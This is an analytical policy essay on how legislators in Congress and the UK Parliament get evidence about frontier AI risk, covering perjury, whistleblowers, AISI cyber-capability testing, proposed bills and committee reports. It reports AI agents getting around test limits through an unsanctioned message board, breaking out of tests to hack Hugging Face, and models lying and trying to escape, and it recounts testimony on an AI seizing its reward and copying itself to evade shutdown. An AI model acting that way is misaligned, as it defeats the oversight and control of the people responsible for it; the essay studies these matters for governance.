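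Warren pressed Jensen Huang on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg earlier in the year. Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026) reports that after the hearing she said he had "demonstrably lied to Congress", called that a felony, and promised to start asking other committee members about referring him to the Justice Department. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huang's answer to such accusations: "I made statements that were truthful." A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

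Any prosecution would depend on Huang's exact words to the senators, since a boast to a reporter is not testimony. Even a perfect count of the chips would leave open the larger question of who uses them. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, was also worried about Chinese developers who use American chips over the internet. A data centre in Singapore could account for every chip while renting all of them to a customer in China.

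The hearing brought out new facts, mostly about Huang and the administration. He disclosed that President Trump had phoned him twice during his brief absence from the top job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. He said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board. He provided much less information about where the chips had gone. Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. When Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know who the end users were because "they're not my customers".

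Senators therefore sought other witnesses and documents. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document even loosely related to the matter. Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena the board, and the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. An order to preserve documents prohibits a company from destroying them, but the committee won't see any until it asks for them or compels Nvidia to hand them over.

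### What a perjury charge can reach

To convict a witness of perjury, American prosecutors must prove that the witness made a false statement that mattered to the proceedings and knew it was false. Huang's opening statement shows how hard that can be. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. Proof that a customer had smuggled chips would not make that statement false. A prosecutor would need to show that people at Nvidia believed the customer was doing so when they made the sale, and that Huang knew this when he testified.

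Vague or evasive answers are even safer for a witness. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer in a bankruptcy case asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead. It was the lawyer's job to notice that the producer hadn't answered the question and to ask it again.

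Many of the answers that committees get about AI safety would not be perjury even if given under oath. "Extensive testing" is hard to prove false because it could mean six months or two weeks. "We take security seriously" is not a statement of fact. A forecast can be perjury only if the witness believes something else. The threat of a penalty also doesn't help when witnesses don't know the answer.

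The law does deter witnesses from making up answers to precise questions. Suppose a senator asks whether OpenAI's staff began using a model before its safety tests had finished. A witness who knows that they did can admit it, refuse to answer, or risk lying. Either of the first two responses would tell the committee something. If the witness doesn't know, the senator can ask who does and call that person next.

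The threat of prosecution also gives companies a reason to send witnesses who know little. A well-briefed head of policy who has never read the logs can truthfully answer "not to my knowledge", and so can a chief executive whose staff keep bad news from him. Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "very willful blindness", a charge that Huang's testimony could hardly prove or disprove.

Documents can settle what a witness knew, or at least help to. If compliance staff had emailed Huang a warning about Megaspeed, the email would show what he was in a position to know, and when. People wrote most of these records before anyone expected a hearing, so they weren't choosing their words for senators. Documents also make oral questions harder to dodge. A member holding a dated test report can ask why its conclusion differs from the published one, without having to hope the witness brings it up.

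The drawbacks of compelling documents are mostly practical. A company can argue for months about trade secrets. It can also answer a broad subpoena with a million pages, and committees have few people who could make sense of them. A narrow request works better, but to write one, a committee has to know which documents exist, and former employees are the people most likely to tell it.

### The price of speaking

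Until recently, former employees could lose a lot of money by telling a committee what exists inside an AI company. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes how Kokotajlo had to choose between nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity and his freedom to speak about the company, and chose to speak. Many sensible people would have signed the terms, which OpenAI dropped in 2024 after journalists reported on them.

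Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he and other AI company employees had signed. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body. They accepted that staff should use this process first once it existed, and that companies could protect trade secrets.

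A March report by the Government Accountability Office, cited by Tech Policy Press, found that sweeping gagging agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Under Rule 21F-17, American securities regulators can punish a company for imposing such terms even if they silence no one. One case in fiscal 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. Legislators could apply a similar rule to AI companies.

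The other gap is that whistleblower laws tend to protect only people who report illegal conduct. Saunders reported that OpenAI had guarded its models badly, and Toner described a launch that went ahead without an internal board's approval. Neither is obviously illegal. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers is California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only disclosures about violations of the law.

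A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fit Saunders's case much better. LawAI explains that it would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, or a security flaw that could let bad actors steal a model, even if the company had broken no law. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says the bill would cover former employees and disclosures to any committee or member of Congress. It also warns that the bill refers to dangers to which the company has failed to respond appropriately, so a developer could argue that its response had been appropriate.

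Limits on who is eligible can undo a whistleblower law. California passed protections for AI staff in 2025, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility. The British business committee's November report lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. Parliamentary privilege gives witnesses a little protection, but it doesn't bind courts in California or stop an American company from dismissing somebody.

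Congressional committees can already help witnesses bound by confidentiality agreements without a new law. A witness who wants to talk can ask for a "friendly subpoena", which creates a legal duty to answer. That duty protects the witness against a former employer far better than volunteering would. Blumenthal's party controlled the Judiciary Committee in 2024, so he could have sought a subpoena for Toner instead of respecting the limits on what she could say.

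### Old knowledge and unhappy leavers

Insiders' knowledge goes out of date, some of it much faster than the rest. Adler had left OpenAI about 22 months before he gave evidence. At the rates Samuel Hammond quoted to Congress, the length of task that AI systems can manage would have grown between ninefold and forty-five-fold in that time, so what Adler knew about the models themselves was almost no use as a guide to the current ones. Company practices, such as who can delay a launch, probably change more slowly, though he was right not to promise that they hadn't changed at all.

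Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued in October that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He works with AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral. Recently dismissed employees know a lot about a company's current practices, but they may also be angry with it. Any such anger is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make evidence such as a log entry false.

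A harder problem is that people who leave over safety and then testify differ from those who stay. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, and perhaps 1% will leave in alarm if it is careful and 10% if it is reckless. A committee could fill a panel of four from either the 20 who leave a careful company or the 200 who leave a reckless one, so four worried witnesses reveal very little about which kind of company it is. Those who stay are skewed the other way, because many own shares in the company and because going to work is easier if they believe it is responsible.

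The committee then selects again from among the people who have left. In September, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the business committee had invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose warning about AI had made headlines. He is not on the list for 13 October, whatever the reason. Committees tend to invite people who give dramatic warnings, and may never contact someone who left with a dull but well-documented complaint about access controls.

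An anonymous survey of current safety staff would better show how common these worries are, if most staff replied. But a committee doesn't need a representative sample to establish a particular fact, because one person who saw a flaw is enough if the records confirm their account. So the most useful question for an insider is which document would prove them right, roughly when it was written, and who has it now. The forecasts that Kokotajlo says OpenAI refused to publish would be a good place to start.

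## Independent testing as evidence for lawmakers

Company documents show a committee only what somebody at the company wrote down. If a developer never noticed that its model can break into a computer network, a subpoena won't reveal it. Somebody has to test the model. That job falls to an outsider, who gets access, measures what the model can do and publishes some of the results. A minister, official or witness then passes a result on to legislators, usually in a sentence or two.

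### From a set of tasks to a minister's sentence

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, gave Parliament one such result on 7 September 2026 in his written statement *Artificial intelligence update*. He said that, according to AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. He added that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

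The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, explains where the number comes from. AISI has a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes.

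AISI does this for the best models of each period and fits an exponential curve to the results. If the length starts at L and doubles every d months, it reaches L × 2^(t/d) after t months. If d is five months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, in a year. A length of 16 minutes would grow to 84 minutes after one year and almost seven and a half hours after two.

The minister had rounded AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, and small differences in doubling time matter over a year. Other testers have produced their own estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

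| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| The minister's rounded figure | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The three most recent measurements are so close that their agreement is unlikely to be a fluke. But they are not fully independent, because Lyptus borrowed METR's method and AISI's is similar. If human completion time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI, all three have the same flaw.

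"Reliably" also needs explaining, because the success rate that matters depends on the use. A hospital would not call software reliable if it failed one time in five. But an attacker can often try again, and with an 80% chance of success per attempt, two independent attempts would give a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

AISI made its estimate in February, so it was seven months old when Narayan passed it on. At that rate, the length would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in the meantime, which made his remark about the newest models the most important part of the sentence. Those models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI did not know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

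It could not easily find out, because the test was nearly too easy for the models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

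### What the doubling leaves out about harm

A fivefold increase in task length does not mean five times as much damage, because the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires and nobody defends the targets during the tests.

The AI Security Institute's more realistic tests, which use simulated company networks, have a similar weakness. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps needed to take over one network in six of ten attempts. It also took over a second network, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. The institute says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would translate against defended, real-world systems.

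Harm also depends on who can use the models. A developer can restrict a dangerous model to approved customers, but this only delays wider access to similar capabilities. In another evaluation, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights when it ran the tests, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously. When a committee hears what a restricted model can do, anyone may therefore be able to download a model with roughly the same capabilities within a year. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, which the task lengths don't measure either.

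Attack reports come closer to measuring harm. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI, and the count does not separate minor attacks from severe ones. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said there was evidence AI had helped in an attack on the work and pensions department the week before.

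### Who lets the testers in

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let the new institute test their models before release. Six months later the Commons science committee reported that some had not done so. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the institute could not get access to some developers' models for this testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish that developer's reasons.

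Access then improved greatly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The weakness of that arrangement became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and defended the request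 by saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, the day before the business committee asked four developers how they work with AISI.

The science committee's 2024 remedy, publicly naming companies that refuse access, would not have helped here. Naming can embarrass a company that refuses for its own convenience, but one that refuses at its government's request can cite that request as its excuse. AISI could still use the models after release, like any other customer, but a warning would then have come too late to influence the launch.

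Giving testers access to a model only once is also not enough, because later versions can perform differently. AISI first tested Mythos Preview before release, then received a newer version, which did better and was the first to beat both simulated networks. A committee that asks whether AISI tested a model should also ask which version it tested and whether customers got that version.

### Four gaps in the November report

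The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its November report a month after access returned. Four of the ten gaps the report identifies concern evidence: the lack of statutory powers for model access, the lack of independent verification of safety claims, the absence of evidence of safety before release, and the absence of mandatory incident reporting.

Statutory access would deal most directly with the events of September, since AISI could demand a model instead of asking for it. But most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's legal reach, as the committee acknowledges. A British power would probably have to rely on these firms' wish to sell in Britain. If Washington repeated its request, the firms would have to disobey one government or the other.

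AISI can learn what a model can do by using it, but verifying a company's claim that it monitors its staff's use of the model, or guards the model against theft, requires someone to examine the company. The report warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. At present, MPs might not even learn of such a disagreement. If both assessments had to go to the relevant committee, members would at least know to ask about it.

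Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it would shift the burden of proof to them. Currently, an outsider who suspects that a model is dangerous has to show it, usually with less access than the developer has. Under the requirement, a committee could start from the developer's dated document and ask what would have counted as failing.

Incident reports would cover problems that planned tests were not designed to find. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether he thought they were adequate. In his statement to Parliament three days later, he described several such incidents and a good deal of new spending, but did not mention any duty on developers to report such incidents.

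The government has since moved towards the committee's position in principle. At the Liaison Committee, Burnham said developers should report incidents rapidly and independent experts should check how they manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Days later, his business secretary rejected a law to require independent testing. If both positions stand, companies will still be able to agree to independent verification and then withdraw from it.

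### Three bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed going further. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards before internal or external use |
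| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give lawmakers the best evidence. Committees now usually hear from a company's head of policy, but under the Act they could call a public official who had tested the model. It is also the only proposal that Hashim describes as covering models before companies use them internally. This is a serious advantage because developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a test shortly before public release can come months after a model has started doing important work.

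MONITOR could produce a written record almost as good, because an application for approval must include reasons. FRONTIER would leave more to the verifiers, and without common standards, two verifiers could approve very different models using very different tests.

One provision in an earlier version of FRONTIER, from July, would have been especially useful to Congress because it required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. That version would also have created a public register of large frontier developers. Three of the four triggers in its definition of a critical safety incident, including theft of a model and loss of control over one, did not require anyone to have been hurt, so legislators would have heard about near misses.

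The same text shows how a definition can determine what testers must measure. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not count information as a risk if people can already get it in much the same form elsewhere. A tester would therefore have to compare a model's answers to questions about viruses with what a person could find without the model, not just show that it answers them. That experiment is harder, but its results would be much closer to what a legislator wants to know.

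The main problem with SAFE is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately. At the minister's rate of doubling every five months, the length of cyber task that models can manage would grow about twelvefold in that time.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A White House task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, and Hashim and colleagues write that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These steps will produce evidence sooner than any bill, but presidents can usually drop requirements they impose, and the reports may not reach a committee.

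### Secrecy, goodwill and old results

Developers object that test reports can give away commercial secrets. They sometimes can, since a detailed account of a model's behaviour may reveal to rivals how the company trained it. But a company can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham talked about his conversations with the developers but did not say whether the redactions were justified. MPs can't judge that from the redacted version, but they could have a specialist adviser read the full one in private and say whether the missing parts change the conclusion.

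The security objection is stronger, because a precise account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But legislators rarely need that much detail. AISI's post on task lengths gives success rates, sample sizes and the main sources of error without explaining how to break into anything. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Over the summer, AISI had an incident of its own during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Narayan said that AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its findings and is now tightening its controls. Committees should question AISI about the incident as closely as they question OpenAI about Hugging Face. Tests need to be run more carefully, but the companies had incidents too, so AISI's hardly justifies leaving all testing to them.

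Dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to dismiss. A tester that expects to need access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The pressure probably varies with the finding. A report that a model is extremely good at hacking can advertise its general ability, while a report that its safeguards fail hurts the developer's business. Lawmakers can therefore be more confident that they will hear about impressive abilities than about weak protections. A legal right to access models would remove most of the pressure on AISI. It would protect private verifiers less if developers choose and pay them, so the yearly independence report in the July bill was a good idea.

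Some critics doubt that a test can predict real-world behaviour at all. Testing on undefended networks makes models look more dangerous than they are, while limiting tokens makes them look less dangerous, and nobody knows which error is larger. Task lengths also don't measure whether a model will stay within its instructions. In the summer's incidents, AI agents took actions their operators had not anticipated while working on tasks the operators had set. Narayan thought existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, but companies may not be applying those measures. Test results are more useful alongside incident reports, because a committee can check whether anyone had tested for the behaviour that caused trouble.

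Even a good result goes out of date quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute's first public analysis of these trends, described some abilities as doubling every eight months. Within a few months the institute had estimated a much faster rate, and by spring two models had exceeded that too. An MP who quoted the report accurately in the summer would still have been wrong about the models.

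The easiest remedy is for committees to ask AISI before each session for its current internal estimate, the date of that estimate and the versions tested. AISI had its 4.7-month figure in February and published it in May, so a committee clerk who wrote in March might have received it two months before the public.

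## Why British committees reached different views of frontier risk

Committee reports go out of date almost as quickly as test results. Four committees of the UK Parliament published five general reports on AI between August 2023 and November 2026. The reports variously described AI catastrophe as a distraction, a problem for later, or a danger growing faster than anyone's ability to manage it.

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, came first. The committee finished its inquiry nine months later, after the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had reported on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out nine weeks before the report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

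| Report | Remit | Who spoke about catastrophe | Tests and incidents available | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, August 2023 | AI's effects on society and how to regulate it | Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen of Oxford | A government taskforce was still setting up | If AI threatens human life, "governance needs to provide protections for national security" |
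| Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | Large language models over the next three years | Stuart Russell, Phil Blunsom and government advisers | Academic studies; AISI was three months old | Existential fears "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers" |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, May 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023, plus Matt Clifford | AISI tests of models already available | Existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored" |
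| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Whether existing law protects human rights from AI | Roman Yampolskiy and Ethan Mollick | Reports of models lying in tests; evidence closed before many of the year's events | "The government must act to protect these fundamental rights" |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | AI adoption, safety and governance | Former OpenAI staff, then developers and AISI | The 2026 incidents and AISI's tests | Frontier models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" |

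The quotations make the committees look further apart than they were, and a committee's view of catastrophic risk is a poor guide to how much law it wanted. The peers who called existential fears exaggerated also thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms, and wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. Three months later the science committee kept existential risk on the agenda, but asked only that the next government be ready to legislate if the existing approach failed. The human rights committee put discrimination, privacy and redress first, yet wanted an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses.

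### Osborne and Cohen before MPs

The science committee launched its inquiry in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT. Its first witnesses, in January 2023, were Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Cohen, a doctoral student. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Cohen told MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone" and explained why.

Cohen said that developers train AI in broadly the way people train dogs with treats, by rewarding the behaviour they want. A dog obeys because it can't get the treats any other way, and the training stops working if it finds the treat cupboard. A bear trained the same way would probably take the treats by force. An AI much cleverer than people could get the most reward by seizing control of how it is rewarded. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep that control, leaving none for humans.

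He limited the claim to systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. AI that only makes predictions or imitates people would not behave like this, so he thought regulators could ban the dangerous designs and leave enormously valuable ones alone.

Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people couldn't just switch the system off. Cohen replied that a system that clever would avoid raising suspicion while people could still switch it off, and might start by copying itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked instead about checking that a model's behaviour was repeatable. Cohen said that running tests would not help much against the danger he had in mind.

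Another MP, Aaron Bell, wondered if this was like the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. Cohen said academics had looked closely at both fears and only the CERN one had gone away. Osborne agreed that the bleak scenario was realistic, and said AI could pose as much risk to humans as humans had posed to the dodo. But he did not think it was near. ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

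The interim report listed "the existential challenge" last of its twelve challenges. It quoted Cohen's comparison of superhuman AI to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that kills everyone when pressed, but its section on the subject omitted his explanation of how AI might kill everyone. Both expert witnesses at Cohen's hearing had taken the danger seriously, so the committee had to look elsewhere for the opposing case. The section ended with remarks by two sceptics, a Meta executive and a magazine editor, which the committee took from a magazine's newsletters.

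Elsewhere in the report, the committee wrote that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but its three parts have not held up equally well. Whether any AI is sentient remains unsettled. Independent decisions are harder to dismiss now that, according to the House of Commons letter of September 2026, OpenAI's agents have used an unsanctioned message board to get around the limits of a test. Self-improvement has partly arrived. In the transcript Byrne published, the prime minister reads out a letter in which AISI says that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. AISI considered it highly uncertain whether AI could do so without any human involvement.

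The final report of May 2024 recommended accepting that some models would remain unexplainable and checking their outputs instead. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that biases might not show up in how a model was built. Testing outputs is a good way to detect bias, because a biased model usually gives biased answers when tested. It is less effective for the hypothetical system Cohen described, which would behave well until it no longer had to.

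### Three years in the Lords

The Lords committee had decided early to focus on the near future. At the opening session, the chair, Tina Stowell, said the inquiry would concentrate on the next three years and wanted to examine "the here and now", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

After about a week of evidence, the peers on the Communications and Digital Committee heard Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and Blunsom, an Oxford professor who was also chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models. In the transcript, *Large language models* (2023), Blunsom put language models in the limited-risk category. Russell didn't completely disagree about the models of the time, but he thought they were one piece of a puzzle that researchers were trying to complete.

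Russell thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can look 60 to 80 moves ahead, but for a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, 70 steps cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning in layers. They decide to attend a committee and only later decide which foot to move first. Russell said some colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but couldn't say with any certainty that it would take more than twenty.

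One peer told him, "It frightened the life out of me." Stowell asked another question before moving on to specific risks, and Baroness Harding then asked what dangers might emerge in the next one to three years. Chris Anley of NCC Group, a security company, said his firm was seeing little or no direct evidence of AI in the cyberattacks it dealt with.

In its discussion of existential risk, the Lords report included Russell's remark about twenty years but not his colleagues' estimate of five. It also cited surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%.

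The peers defined a disaster, and the period over which they judged its likelihood, more clearly than the other committees did. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged one unlikely within three years. They were almost certain that no existential disaster would occur in that time, and thought it highly likely that none would within a decade.

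The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027 and its ten-year forecast until 2034. Neither kind of AI disaster has happened so far. The committee was also right that increasingly capable open models would spread. Its section on catastrophe described AI agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. It noted research suggesting that such abilities did not yet exist, but would not rule out a sudden leap. About two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack demonstrated a dangerous ability without causing a catastrophe, so the committee was right to treat the two as separate questions.

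Concern about existential risk has not faded as they had hoped it would. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

The weakest step in the report is the inference that the danger is "exaggerated" because it is "not within three years". How urgent a danger is depends on how long it takes to prepare for it. If reliable controls took fifteen years to develop, a danger twelve years away would already be urgent. Cohen had made much the same argument to MPs, saying that nobody knew when superhuman AI would arrive, so it was safer to prepare for an early date.

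Lord Strasburger complained in the Lords debate that existential risk got only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). He compared precautions against a tiny chance of disaster to fire insurance on a house. His count is right, but his complaint is a little harsh, because the report has another thirteen paragraphs on catastrophic risk and six on the spread of open models, for a total of 26, or a tenth. The insurance argument also requires a rough estimate of what the precautions would cost and how likely the disaster is, since people can imagine far more disasters than a government can afford to insure against.

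### Capture and groupthink

The peers' second reason for wanting less attention on extreme risks was that they thought the government was listening to too narrow a group. In April 2023 ministers had announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI and encourage its adoption. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and the government had disbanded two advisory boards with broader interests. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that ministers had entered "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The minister said the government had closed the boards because it needed to be more agile.

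The committee asked for outside critics, systematic challenges to policy, and ethicists and social scientists among AISI's advisers. These requests were sensible whatever one thinks of superintelligence, because a department that consults only people who agree with each other will struggle to notice mistakes they all share.

But a warning about capture doesn't establish which risks are exaggerated. Andreessen Horowitz, the investor that had wrongly claimed the black box problem was solved, was among those who told the peers that big companies might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to keep out competitors. It had its own financial reasons to want lighter rules. Large closed developers may gain from fear of open models, and investors in open models may gain from dismissing that fear, so it is worth checking the evidence for a claim as well as who is making it.

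### "Eleven" out of ten

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. In December it questioned Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI's effects on work and education. The uncorrected transcript is titled *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

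Desmond Swayne called the right to life the most fundamental human right, and asked Yampolskiy and Mollick how worried they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick, who was there partly as the more sceptical of the two, said four or five, which is still a high level of worry about the possible destruction of the world. He told members not to let his answer discourage them from listening to those who would say eleven.

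Yampolskiy mainly argued that no company had published a scientific paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control a superintelligence. Tests had already shown existing models lying and trying to escape. He said prediction markets pointed to roughly human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and he thought a 90% chance was reasonable. He did not make clear whether he meant by 2030 or within the ten years Lord Murray had asked about, and the committee never found out because Murray next asked how to stop superintelligence.

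Mollick was wary of such figures. He said that in 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Systems from two companies did so in 2025. This miss weakens confident reassurance, though it doesn't prove that forecasts of human-level AI are also too cautious. Mollick advised planning for several possible futures.

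The Joint Committee on Human Rights did not mention superintelligence in the summary or chapter headings of its final report. The report concentrates on harms such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, systems that disproportionately profile Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. These harms have identifiable victims, whom the law can often help. The committee could offer legal expertise on redress but had little to add on how to control a superintelligence.

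The committee's remit allowed it to cover the subject, as Swayne's question showed, but it chose other priorities. Its main findings describe existing harms and gaps in the law, so events haven't tested them as they have the Lords' forecasts. The committee acknowledged that much had happened since it stopped taking evidence, and said it might return to the subject.

### A report in four weeks

The business committee took its first evidence on 13 October 2026 and agreed its report on 10 November. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry had lasted nineteen months, according to its record. Working quickly let the business committee use recent events, including agents that had broken out of tests and accessed government systems. It could also cite a warning, published by the head of MI5 on the day of the first session, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and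 biological weapons.

The report's main finding compares how fast frontier AI improves with how fast people learn to manage the risks. The finding is hard to test because AISI measures parts of AI's improvement but nobody has a comparable measure of progress in managing the risks, and the report's summary gives no probability or date for a catastrophe. In a year, MPs could at least check how many of the ten gaps they listed had closed and compare that with AISI's latest results.

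The finding is consistent with the Lords' forecast, because a danger can outgrow the controls on it for years before anyone dies. The incidents support the committee's claim that controls are failing, but they provide much less evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Facts, witnesses and questions

All four committees heard alarming testimony, so that alone can't explain why their views differed. The science committee had the least balanced panel, as both of its experts considered the bleak scenario realistic, but it still advised policymakers to concentrate on the present. The business committee's witnesses may have been more persuasive because some of them had worked at OpenAI and could describe what they had seen there. Cohen, Russell and Yampolskiy mostly offered arguments about systems that did not yet exist.

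New facts clearly mattered too. In 2023 Anley said that his firm saw almost no AI in real attacks, but by November 2026 the prime minister was telling MPs about a surge in reports of such attacks. A much milder form of the escape that Metcalfe had called unrealistic had also happened, and a company had to explain it.

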